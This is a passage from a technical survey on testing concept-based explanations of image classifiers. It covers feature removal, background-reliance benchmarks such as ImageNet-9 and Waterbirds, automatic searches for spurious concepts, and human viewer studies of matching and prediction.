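Instead of editing the photograph, researchers can remove a concept from the feature vectors and then run the rest of the network. This avoids visible holes and outlines. At a linear last layer, however, removing a concept lowers the logit by exactly the relevance that MCD assigns to it, whichever decomposition is used. Removal can therefore contradict the explanation only at an earlier layer, where the rest of the computation isn't linear.

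Leakage also means that removing features has a different effect from removing pixels. In the earlier example of mixed evidence, deleting the features at the face's location lowers the total by 3.6 units, but hiding the face's pixels lowers it by only 2. The first drop measures how much the classifier uses the features at that location, and the second measures how much it uses the face itself.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed individual items of a sparse autoencoder and turned the result back into a picture. They worked with patch vectors from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two general-purpose image models. For a patch vector $h$ that contains the amount $z_k$ of item $k$, they computed

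$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the item's direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the item and setting it to 2 doubles it. The formula keeps everything else in $h$, so errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction don't affect the result. They changed only the patches where the item was most active, and a separate network then drew an image from the edited vectors.

The pictures can separate properties that occur together. In one example, an item was most active on birds with pale tails, so it could have stood for the tail's colour or position, or for a bird in flight. Increasing the item's activity turned the tail whiter, which suggests that it stood for colour.

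Gu and colleagues tested whether such edited pictures help in general by having a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, choose which of two similar photographs activated an item more. They varied the evidence the model saw about the item beforehand. For items from DINOv3 on a collection of North American birds, the model was right 66.3 per cent of the time after seeing photographs that strongly activated the item. Adding photographs with low activation raised this to 73.0 per cent, and adding the edited pictures as well raised it to 74.8 per cent. In the other seven combinations of model and dataset, the edited pictures brought a similar or smaller gain in six and a slight loss in one. The edited pictures are useful, but they helped much less than ordinary photographs with low activation.

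Gu and colleagues also fed the edited pictures back into the image model to check whether each item had changed in the intended direction. Patch items did so in 64.4 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Items that describe the whole image, which the researchers changed indirectly through patch items, did so in 87.0 per cent. A picture of a patch item's effect is therefore often misleading.

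Strong edits, like a grey patch, can also produce combinations of features that no photograph would. When Gu and colleagues pushed the patch vectors directly along the gradient of a whole-image item, the item rose by 342.5 inside the network. When they drew the edited picture and fed it back in, the item was 18.5 lower than without the edit.

These experiments measure how items respond, so they don't show that a classifier uses or needs those items. Klotz and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from edited photographs to dictionary items, and their results have the same limitation. To test a "dog's face" item, a researcher would first hide the face's pixels and check that the item weakens. Hiding the body would have to leave the item nearly unchanged, since otherwise it would respond to more than the face. The researcher would then suppress the item at an earlier layer of an actual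 classifier and check that the golden retriever logit falls.

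## Whether the background can be told apart from the animal

The grass map in the golden retriever example shows where grass is present, not whether it raises the logit. Even if grass has high relevance, it may favor both golden retriever and Labrador over a class such as "sofa" without affecting the choice between the two breeds.

Whether a classifier counts as relying on the background also depends on which background replaces the original, since every photograph has some background. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) specifies the replacement in its definition for single photographs. The classifier relies on the background if it classifies the object correctly against a background from the object's own class, but a background from a random class changes the answer or lowers the probability of the right class by at least 0.20. The threshold is arbitrary, but the comparison is sensible because both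 pictures are composites.

### How extraction methods treat the background

ACE and HU-MCD turn a lawn into one or more segments, which may form their own cluster. MCD can also find a background concept, but any background it doesn't assign to a named concept ends up in the orthogonal complement. A ranking of the named concepts would omit that background even if it contributed a lot to the logit.

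MACE (Model Agnostic Concept Extractor) learns concepts with an additional network attached to the classifier. Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) applied it to a VGG16 that distinguishes ten kinds of animal, and had it learn ten concepts per class. Each concept's map is a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, with negative values set to zero. A small network turns the map into a list of 32 numbers, $e_j$, and the relevance of concept $j$ is $r_j = \theta_j \cdot e_j$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta_j$ so that the sum of the relevances, converted to a probability, matches the classifier's probability for the class.

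In most of the photographs that Kumar and colleagues show, the background concept had "very high relevance", which they take as a sign that the background contributes a lot to the prediction. The method can also explain the probability of a class that the classifier didn't choose. In a zebra photograph, one concept from another class matched the background because it resembled that class's usual background, and a tiger concept matched the zebra's stripes. In a wolf photograph with fox as the second most probable class, only the legs counted in favour of fox.

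The relevances are weak evidence about the background, because they come from the added network and training constrains mainly their sum. MACE's training also pushes each concept's list $e_j$ to be nearly the same in all photographs of a class, so each relevance is nearly constant within a class. Moving two units of relevance from "face" to "background" would then fit those photographs equally well, although photographs of other classes somewhat limit such shifts.

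Removing the background alone would have been a good check. Kumar and colleagues instead removed the regions of all the concepts together, because the classifier could compensate for losing a single one, such as the ears. They discarded concepts with positive relevance in more than half of the test images. This counts in MACE's favour, because it should have excluded any background common to most of the ten animals.

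Using HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues found a cluster of human hands for the tailed frog, presumably because people often hold these small frogs up to the camera. They present it as a spurious correlation, a pattern that occurs with the label in the photographs but has no real connection to it. The cluster alone doesn't show that a hand raises the tailed frog logit, and a hand might equally raise the logits of other small animals that people hold. One could test this by replacing the hand with a leaf and comparing how all these logits change.

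### Replacing the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the standard dataset for such tests. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, bird and insect, with 450 test images each. The researchers cut out the objects with a segmentation program and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

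| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out | From another image of the same class | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out | From an image of a random class | 76.3% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered by a box of repeated background | Unchanged | 17.8% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which they call the BG-gap. Here it is 6 percentage points. Accuracy drops more than twice as much between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, although the new background still fits the class. Cutting and pasting therefore lowers accuracy more than the wrong kind of background does, and a comparison with the original photographs would greatly overstate background reliance.

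The BG-gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet, but 13 to 22 points for networks trained on only the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain this difference by the number of training images or by how finely the classes were divided. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40 to 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, so the backgrounds contain much more information about the class than the ResNet-50 in the table uses.

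Xiao and colleagues also searched over many backgrounds and found, for 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one that made a network choose the background's class. This figure is a worst case. Their estimate that networks need the background for about 35 per cent of the images seems too high. They count images that a network classifies correctly in the original version but not in Mixed-Rand, and the network would probably also misclassify some of these on a same-class background because of the cutting and pasting.

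RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with outlines of the objects, allows a test without pasting. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with a noisy object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with a noisy background, and $\bar a$ their average. The relative foreground sensitivity is

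$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

The RFS is the accuracy with a noisy background minus the accuracy with a noisy object, divided by the largest difference possible between two accuracies with the same average. If the accuracies are 80 per cent with a noisy background and 60 per cent with a noisy object, the RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative RFS means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object.

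Most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background on average, but for ships and birds the background often mattered more. Heatmaps of some of these images marked water around ships, and branches and feeders around birds. But the heatmaps overlapped with the objects about equally for all the networks, while the noise test found large differences between the networks. A heatmap that covers the animal is therefore a poor guide to how much a network depends on the background.

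### More recent measurements

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset that combines cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes with 1,137 backgrounds. They made the backgrounds by removing the original objects and filling the holes with generated content. Showing an object on black, white or noise instead of its natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. Given only the background, six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing among 1,000 classes.

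This is much further above chance than the 17.8 per cent on ImageNet-9, where guessing gives 11 per cent. One likely reason is how the object was removed. A box also removes everything near the animal, such as the branch under a bird, whereas a filled outline leaves those surroundings in place.

Bersch and colleagues also varied how well object and background fit together. They measured the distance between two classes by the angle between their weight vectors, averaged over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The classifiers used to measure distance were much like those being tested, so the result could be partly circular. Distances based on separately trained image models gave the same decline, but distances based on the meanings of the class names did not. With some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones,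 objects instead became easier to recognise as the distance grew.

In a vision transformer, some errors occurred even though many patch vectors favoured the right object. A concept map could therefore highlight a correctly detected animal even when the background determined the classification.

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of three vision-language models on ImageNet-9 by 17 to 19 points. This drop is relative to accuracy on the original images, so we can't compare it with the BG-gap of 6 to 14 points.

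Any new background changes a classifier's scores somewhat. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measured this with 23,176 composite images that kept the bird, its position and its size fixed. In three vision-language models, switching the background between land and water changed the score margin of the predicted class only 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. Without the same-type comparison, most of the change would have looked like an effect of habitat.

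Revealing a photograph to a model patch by patch can also exaggerate the background's importance. Lei You compared 72 models on pairs of images with the same object and different backgrounds, with both images in each pair starting from the same blurred image. The models responded about 80 per cent more to the background when the images were revealed patch by patch than when the whole image was gradually sharpened. The part of the response that agreed with the difference between the complete images hardly changed. On pairs where the complete images gave nearly the same output, the response grew more than fourfold.

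Composites are unusual pictures. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes an alternative, CounterAnimal, which compares real photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds. These photographs have no pasted edges, but the animals in the two groups may also differ in pose or distance from the camera.

### Background evidence at the animal's location

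A swap measures the background's total effect, but it doesn't say where a map will show that effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of composites in which the kind of bird is correlated with a land or water background. They ran a classifier on each image $x$ and on a version $x'$ without the original background. At each layer $l$, they replaced only the features at the background's locations with those from $x'$ and let the network finish. If $z$ is the logit of the predicted class and $z_l$ is its value after the replacement, the share of the background's effect that the replacement removes is

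$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}.$$

In early layers, the replacement removed most of the effect. $W_l$ became low at a median depth of 61 per cent of the layers in a ResNet-50 and 57 per cent in a vision transformer, and stayed low in later layers. By that depth, much of the background's influence no longer depended on the features at the background's locations.

For a network that ends by averaging, $W_l$ at the last grid equals the share of the background's effect that a relevance map would place on the background. When $W_l$ is low, the map places most of that effect on the bird. ICE and MCD usually extract their concepts from this grid, so they could attribute evidence from the water to "bird". This misattribution may be weaker in ordinary classifiers, because training on the Waterbirds labels makes a network more likely to use the background, and Wang and Lu kept only images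 in which the background had a clear effect.

### Signals that nobody thought to test

People often use explanations to look for shortcuts they don't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds, after adding an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

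They confirmed that a classifier $f$ relied on the signal with a spurious score. If $j$ is the class that had the signal in training, the score is

$$SC_j = P\big(f(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

The score is the probability that adding the signal to an image changes the classifier's prediction from another class to $j$. A classifier counted as spurious if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and signal. This study therefore has a known right answer, unlike most studies of explanations.

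The concept-based method was TCAV, which tests only concepts that the user chooses. When the user tested for the tag or the stripes, TCAV revealed the classifier's reliance on them. It did poorly on the blurred background even when the user tested for it. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, such as clinical features of the X-rays, the scores of spurious and normal classifiers did not differ significantly. TCAV had few false alarms, whereas heatmaps often marked a tag that the classifier didn't use.

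Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For spurious classifiers, the median was 4 without an explanation. With TCAV, it was 3 without a warning about possible spurious signals and 2 with one. TCAV with a warning was the only condition in which participants rejected the spurious classifiers. But the warning also lowered the median for normal classifiers with TCAV from 4 to 3, so some of the effect was probably general suspicion.

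The study did not include methods that extract concepts without the user's help. Such a method can find concepts nobody thought of, like the hands in the frog photographs. Blur would probably still be hard to identify, because a segmentation program outlines a lawn much the same way whether it is sharp or blurred, and the viewer may see only "grass".

*Hide and Seek* describes a possible warning sign that doesn't require naming the shortcut. As an artificial shortcut became more common in the training data, the explanations gave less weight to the real concepts. This weight correlated with the classifier's loss of accuracy without the shortcut, at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. However, someone with only one classifier has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

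### Searching for spurious concepts automatically

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, propose a search that needs no list of suspects. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, on a vision transformer. It approximates the steps that process each patch's vector separately, using a dictionary of concepts for each layer. Each concept $s$ has output vectors $d_{s,l}$, which it adds at later layers $l$, and each concept $t$ has an input vector $e_t$ that determines what activates it. The strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$ is

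$$w_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_l d_{s,l}\Big) \cdot e_t,$$

where the sum covers the layers between the two concepts. The number depends only on learned weights, so it is the same for every photograph.

For each class, the search starts with the concept that most influences the logit and looks for other concepts that are strongly connected to it but rarely active in photographs of the class. It labels these spurious. For "hummingbird" it found a bird feeder, and for "freight car" it found graffiti. An earlier search that relied on human inspection had already found both.

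Chen and colleagues also tested whether the connections affect the classifier's accuracy. In 50 classes, they replaced the activity of the ten most strongly connected concepts with its average. Accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent for CLIP and from 70 to 44 per cent for a transformer trained on ImageNet, while replacing random concepts had little effect. For this test, they had multiplied each connection by how often its two concepts are active together because, they explain, a strong connection between concepts that are rarely active together can be mere interference. But the search for spurious concepts looks for such connections, so some of its results may be interference.

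The definition of "causal" is also a problem, because it covers any concept that is strongly connected and often present. If most photographs of golden retrievers show grass, a classifier that relies on the grass would pass. Chen and colleagues combine three photograph collections to reduce the bias of any one, but photographers' habits are likely to be similar in all three. The search therefore seems better suited to finding objects that occasionally appear with an animal, such as feeders, than to finding its usual background.

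In a further experiment on Waterbirds, they suppressed the concepts that mattered for only one of the two kinds of background. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48 to 71 per cent, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell only from 98 to 95 per cent. This is good evidence that the suppressed concepts affected the decision, but a general shift towards answering "waterbird" could explain part of the gain, since both groups have land backgrounds. They also knew beforehand that the background was the problem.

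The search improves on TCAV for finding signals nobody thought to test, but two examples are not enough to show how many it misses. A person still has to look at the images to recognise a feeder. Adebayo and colleagues add that someone who knows the subject must decide whether a signal is spurious.

### Habitats, waterlines and outlines

That decision is hard for habitats. Ducks live on water, so a birdwatcher would reasonably use the lake to identify a distant, blurry bird. In the experiments of Wang and Lu, removing the background from Waterbirds images raised accuracy from 76 to 86 per cent for the group that the classifier handled worst, but lowered it from 98 to 93 per cent for birds in their usual surroundings. Experiments can show whether a classifier relies on the lake, but whether it should depends on where people will use it. Relying on the lake helps when sorting holiday photographs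 but makes it harder to find escaped ducks in a city.

It can also be unclear which pixels belong to the background. A duck's legs are under water, and its body shapes the ripples around it. If the duck is pasted onto another lake, it is still on water, but the ripples are gone. A drop in the logit could then mean that the classifier used the duck's waterline, which most people wouldn't call background reliance. The 7-by-7 grid of a ResNet-50 makes this worse, since a cell at the waterline covers both feathers and water. Reporting results separately for the duck, the open water and a strip between them would be more informative. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly found that training classifiers to ignore shortcuts was easiest when the shortcut could be isolated from the object.

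Removing the animal can leave its outline behind. One version of ImageNet-9 replaces the object with a black area of the same shape, so a "background only" picture of a dog contains a dog's silhouette. The versions that replace a box around the object hide its shape but still reveal its rough size and position. The same problem affects concept maps. A grass concept that is active everywhere except on the dog has a dog-shaped hole in its map, and features near the edge of the hole may respond to the dog's outline. To check for this, a researcher could cut a cat-shaped hole into the background of a dog photograph. If the cat logits rise, the classifier is responding to the outline rather than the grass.

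## What human viewers can confirm

Even if a pixel test shows that the evidence marked on a dog's head comes from the head, it takes a person to call the marked region a "face". Researchers therefore show concepts to volunteers. Their studies measure four different things:

- Coherence: do a concept's example images look like instances of one thing?
- Naming: do different viewers give the concept the same name?
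- Matching: can viewers tell which concept a highlighted region in a new photograph belongs to?
- Prediction: can viewers use the explanation to work out what the classifier will answer?

Only prediction depends on the classifier's decisions. Suppose someone changes a network's class weights so that a head concept, which MCD has extracted from the last grid, no longer contributes to any logit. The concept's map and example images stay the same, so viewers would find it just as coherent, give it the same name and match it equally well. Only viewers who had to predict the classifier's answers from "it relies on the head" could notice a difference, because they would make more mistakes.

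### Matching regions to concepts

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD, MCD and ACE in an online study with 41 participants. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, each represented by ten typical examples. Participants had to choose the candidate that the highlighted region belonged to, using only what was inside the highlight. They also marked which candidates they could recognise and described each of those in one or two words.

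To compare the descriptions, the researchers turned them into vectors with GloVe, a word list in which words from similar contexts have similar vectors. The similarity of two descriptions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

It should be high when two people describe the same concept, and low between descriptions of different concepts from one class.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
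|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable, with a description of their own | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Each participant answered five questions per method, so the matching scores correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers out of 205. HU-MCD's lead is much too large to be due to chance. It is less clear whether MCD did better than guessing. A single random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time, but participants could choose up to three candidates, and three random choices would include the right one 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent, which raises the averages somewhat.

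MCD's concepts were slightly more recognisable than ACE's but harder to match. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that the MCD concepts for a class looked very similar, so people could recognise each one but not tell them apart. The descriptions support this, since two people describing the same MCD concept agreed only slightly more than two people describing different ones (0.41 against 0.38). For HU-MCD, the difference was large (0.49 against 0.28).

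These similarities don't show that people agreed on a part. The words "head" and "body" occur in similar contexts, so two viewers could still get a fairly high score if one described a concept as "head" and the other as "body".

### Head and fur in front of an audience

The viewer study's result seems to contradict Vielhaben and colleagues, whose MCD put a golden retriever's head and fur in separate regions. But they showed this in a single photograph and didn't ask viewers to identify the regions. The viewer study also averages over ten classes, so its results for retrievers may have been better than for the rest.

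Both results could also be right about the same dog, because two concepts can occupy clearly different subspaces and still look alike on screen if each appears as a few coarse blocks over golden fur. Poor matching would then be a problem with the display. HU-MCD's regions are easier to match because SAM cuts them out along the edges of objects. A viewer can match one cut-out head to ten others without any help from the classifier.

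A fairer comparison would swap the two methods' displays, colouring SAM's segments by the strength of MCD's concepts and drawing HU-MCD's concepts on the classifier's own 7-by-7 grid. If matching accuracy depended on the display rather than the method, the 39-point gap between HU-MCD and MCD would mostly reflect the quality of the outlines. The study also had no control with concepts from another network. Viewers might match clusters of SAM segments based on an unrelated model's features just as easily, although those clusters would contain no information about the classifier being explained.

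The inventors of HU-MCD ran the study themselves, which matters because they decided how to display the competing methods and how many concepts MCD should extract (at least five per class, to provide enough candidates). There is no sign that they did this unfairly, and they used the same ten classes that MCD's inventors had used to test MCD. Still, such choices can easily change the result by several points, though probably not by 39. *ConEx* (2026) has since used nearly the same protocol with 58 participants, also to evaluate a method it introduces.

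### More matching studies, from 2026

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) describe a method that learns a dictionary of 1,024 concepts from DINOv2's patch vectors and assigns each location in a photograph to exactly one of them. They asked 120 people to compare its concepts with those of CFM and of PIP-Net, a classifier based on learned typical patches. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each concept showed the same visual feature. In separate questions, they saw a concept's example patches and a new photograph with four marked regions, and chose the region that matched the concept. They could also answer "None of the above", so guessing would be right at most 25 per cent of the time.

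| Photographs | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| PartImageNet | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| All | 69.1% | 60.1% | 51.5% |

(The main text gives 53 per cent for CFM overall.)

The consistency ratings and the matching scores disagreed on both birds and PartImageNet. On birds, people rated DisParQ's concepts significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but matched both methods' concepts about equally accurately. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings but matched DisParQ's concepts 16 points more accurately than PIP-Net's. Consistency ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a matching test, even within a single study.

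In the matching task, the correct answer was the region where the model had placed the concept, so participants predicted the location of a highlight, not the model's answer. Pardyl and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they present the task as a measure of how well people can predict the model's reasoning. A viewer who chose the head for a "head" concept would be right even if the model had used information from the body to place the concept there. Elsewhere in the paper, Pardyl and colleagues are more cautious and warn that even visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations.

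Bianchi and colleagues tested their method, ABC, against CRAFT in a matching game. Players saw an example image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. They earned one point for choosing only the right group and half a point for choosing two groups that included it. The 216 players whose answers counted scored 94.91 per cent with ABC and 69.33 per cent with CRAFT. Experience with machine learning made no significant difference.

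Some of this lead comes from filtering. ABC discards concepts whose example images are too dissimilar and can merge near-duplicates, which leaves 4 to 12 concepts per class. CRAFT used its default of ten, and Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these overlapped. Removing confusing concepts is sensible if the goal is a readable explanation, but a classifier may rely on a pattern that looks confusing to people, such as a mixture of muzzle, collar and shadow. A filter for coherence could raise the matching score by deleting this concept, even though the classifier uses it.

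The removal tests in the same paper support the same conclusion. ABC scored about 26 points higher than the other method with viewers, but the two had comparable results when the researchers removed the concepts from photographs and measured the logit.

### Dividing a concept until it makes sense

Fel and colleagues tested whether people find CRAFT's sub-concepts, which are taken from an earlier layer, easier to understand than the concepts they were derived from. They ran two tests of coherence with 36 machine learning experts and 37 non-experts. In one, the intruder test, participants saw five image crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts succeeded 70.2 per cent of the time with the original concepts and 74.8 per cent with sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Non-experts improved from 61.1 to 67.0 per cent, which was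 just statistically significant.

In the other test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group it fitted better. Both audiences chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. A crop will usually seem to fit a narrow group better than the broad group containing it, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Groups of crops chosen only because another network represents them similarly would have been a good control, unlike randomly chosen narrow groups. A clearer sub-concept such as "nose" can also be less directly tied to the classifier's decision, since later layers may blend it with eyes and ears.

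### Predicting the classifier's answers

Fel and colleagues also ran a prediction test, using a benchmark that some of them had helped to design. Participants studied photographs along with the classifier's answers and an explanation, and then predicted its answers for new photographs without further help. The usefulness of an explanation is

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{average accuracy with the explanation}}{\text{average accuracy without it}}.$$

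The three tasks used a biased classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves, leaves that are hard for non-experts to classify, and a classifier's mistakes on red foxes and kit foxes. The table gives participants' accuracy, averaged over three sessions.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
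| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, example images only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, with maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence that people can learn something true about a classifier from concept-based explanations. CRAFT's utility on that task is 1.53, and adding the maps to the example images raised the score by almost ten points. On the leaves, CRAFT beat the best ordinary heatmap by only about one point. On the foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation, possibly because they inferred a plausible rule from the concepts that the classifier did not follow.

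A perfect explanation would not help someone who misreads the photograph. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, with 125 participants and a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms. Their explanations are weighted sums of named concepts. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. Three groups of participants marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface calculated the scores of four classes and took the highest as the prediction. A fourth group saw only ten example images per class.

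| Explanation | Concepts found | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The researchers used only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would lead to the classifier's answer. Someone who recognised every concept would therefore have scored 100 per cent. Participants fell a third short of that entirely because they misjudged which concepts were present. The advantage over plain example images is too small to mean much, because individual scores varied by more than 20 points around each average.

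Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, but the evidence for this exact limit is weak. They didn't test recognition with more than 32, and prediction accuracy was about the same with 8 as with 32. The limit comes mainly from what people preferred: 82 per cent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. But the decline in recognition also matters for animals. Grobrügge and colleagues report that HU-MCD divides the golden retriever class into 13 concepts, with a completeness score of 0.67. Viewers in their matching study saw only five candidates at a time, which is easier than keeping track of all 13 and the remainder.

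Prediction tests can miss a wrong explanation, because it can still lead to the right predictions. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "golden retriever" whenever it detects golden fur, but a viewer believes that it relies on the face. Of 100 test photographs, 60 show a retriever with its face visible, 5 show one from behind, and 35 show other animals without golden fur. The viewer is wrong only about the 5 and scores 95 per cent. The test would need many more photographs like those 5, for which the two explanations lead to different predictions, to reveal the viewer's error.

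*Two4Two* (2021) introduced a synthetic dataset for this kind of problem, with two made-up kinds of object, Peaky and Stretchy, and biases that researchers can control independently. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants had trouble interpreting concepts discovered automatically from these pictures and could not identify the attributes that mattered. The features in the pictures overlap in space, much as a dog's face and fur do, so this failure is a more relevant precedent for our question than the success with huskies and wolves.

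### Confident misreadings

People can also be confident when they misread an explanation. The researchers who introduced TCAV trained networks on captioned photographs and knew roughly whether the picture or the caption mattered more to each network. They showed 50 people heatmaps for these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. Participants judged correctly 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

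Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, add that people were almost always right when they saw TCAV scores instead of heatmaps. But the original account of the experiment describes only tasks with heatmaps, where the researchers compared participants' answers with TCAV scores they had calculated themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence against trusting one's reading of a heatmap, but it shouldn't count as a successful user test of TCAV.

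Concept-based explanations replace the heatmap with example images, which viewers can misread in a different way. If every example of a "head" concept shows a dog's head in front of a lawn, the concept may stand for the lawn, but confirmation bias can keep a viewer who expects a dog classifier to rely on heads from considering that.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people notice such a repeated background. They showed 59 participants a simulated AI system that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Five concept images explained each decision. Features the system used were the same in all five images, while other features varied. Participants then rated the system from 0 to 100.

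| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A repeated background should have lowered the rating, because it suggests that the system relies on the scenery. Instead, ratings were slightly higher with a repeated background, though not significantly. Two thirds of the participants (40) hardly distinguished between repeated and varied backgrounds, 14 preferred the repeated background, and only 5 preferred a varied one, although an instruction video had explicitly warned them that concept images can be too similar. When the distance from the tracks varied, participants gave higher ratings to a repeated background, as if they were giving the system credit for getting at least something right.

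Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced the hard question of what the system represents with the easier one of which features matter for danger. Someone who does the same with a picture of a retriever will ask whether a face is a good way to recognise a dog, decide that it is, and approve the explanation. The system was simulated and the participants were novices, so experts looking at a real classifier might do better. But real backgrounds are harder to notice because they seldom repeat exactly. In Müller's earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants also failed to distinguish concept images that generalised sensibly from ones that were wrong.

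Müller and Klausing note that people's ratings of a system depend strongly on whether they agree with its answer. This is a problem for questionnaires such as the one in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which used only photographs that the model had classified correctly and presented volunteers with the statement that there is "a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction". Volunteers can judge whether a face would be a sensible reason to answer "golden retriever", but they can't see whether the model used the face to reach that answer.

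### How much agreement is worth

How strongly agreement among viewers supports the conclusion depends on how often they would agree if the conclusion were false. Let $U$ mean that the classifier uses the face, and let $A$ mean that viewers agree the map shows a face. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(U \mid A)}{P(\text{not } U \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid U)}{P(A \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}.$$

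Suppose we start with even odds that the classifier uses the face. If a segmentation model draws the outlines, viewers might agree in 90 per cent of cases when the classifier uses the face and in 80 per cent when it doesn't. Their agreement would change the odds to 9 to 8, raising the probability that the classifier uses the face from 50 to 53 per cent. Asking 4,000 people instead of 40 would make us surer that viewers agree, but it wouldn't change the 90 or the 80. Now suppose that hiding the face lowers the logit much more than hiding other areas in 90 per cent of cases when the classifier uses the face, and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. That result would raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence seems realistic.

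Viewers' agreement is more informative for ICE and MCD, which don't use a segmentation model, than for HU-MCD. If ICE or MCD produces a map that everyone recognises as a face, the classifier's own features must distinguish faces from other things to some extent, and training tends to produce features that are useful for something. A defender of viewer studies could therefore reasonably argue that 80 per cent is too high for these methods. But viewers' agreement doesn't show which decisions depend on the face. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a network could use dogs' faces to tell dogs from cats and still separate golden retrievers from Labradors by their coats.

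### Better uses for viewers

Human viewers are most useful before and after the experiments that test the classifier. Before a researcher can hide "the face", someone has to decide which parts of the animal that includes. If half of the viewers call a concept "muzzle" and the other half call it "dog seen from the front", the researcher should test both regions. An average similarity score conceals this useful disagreement.

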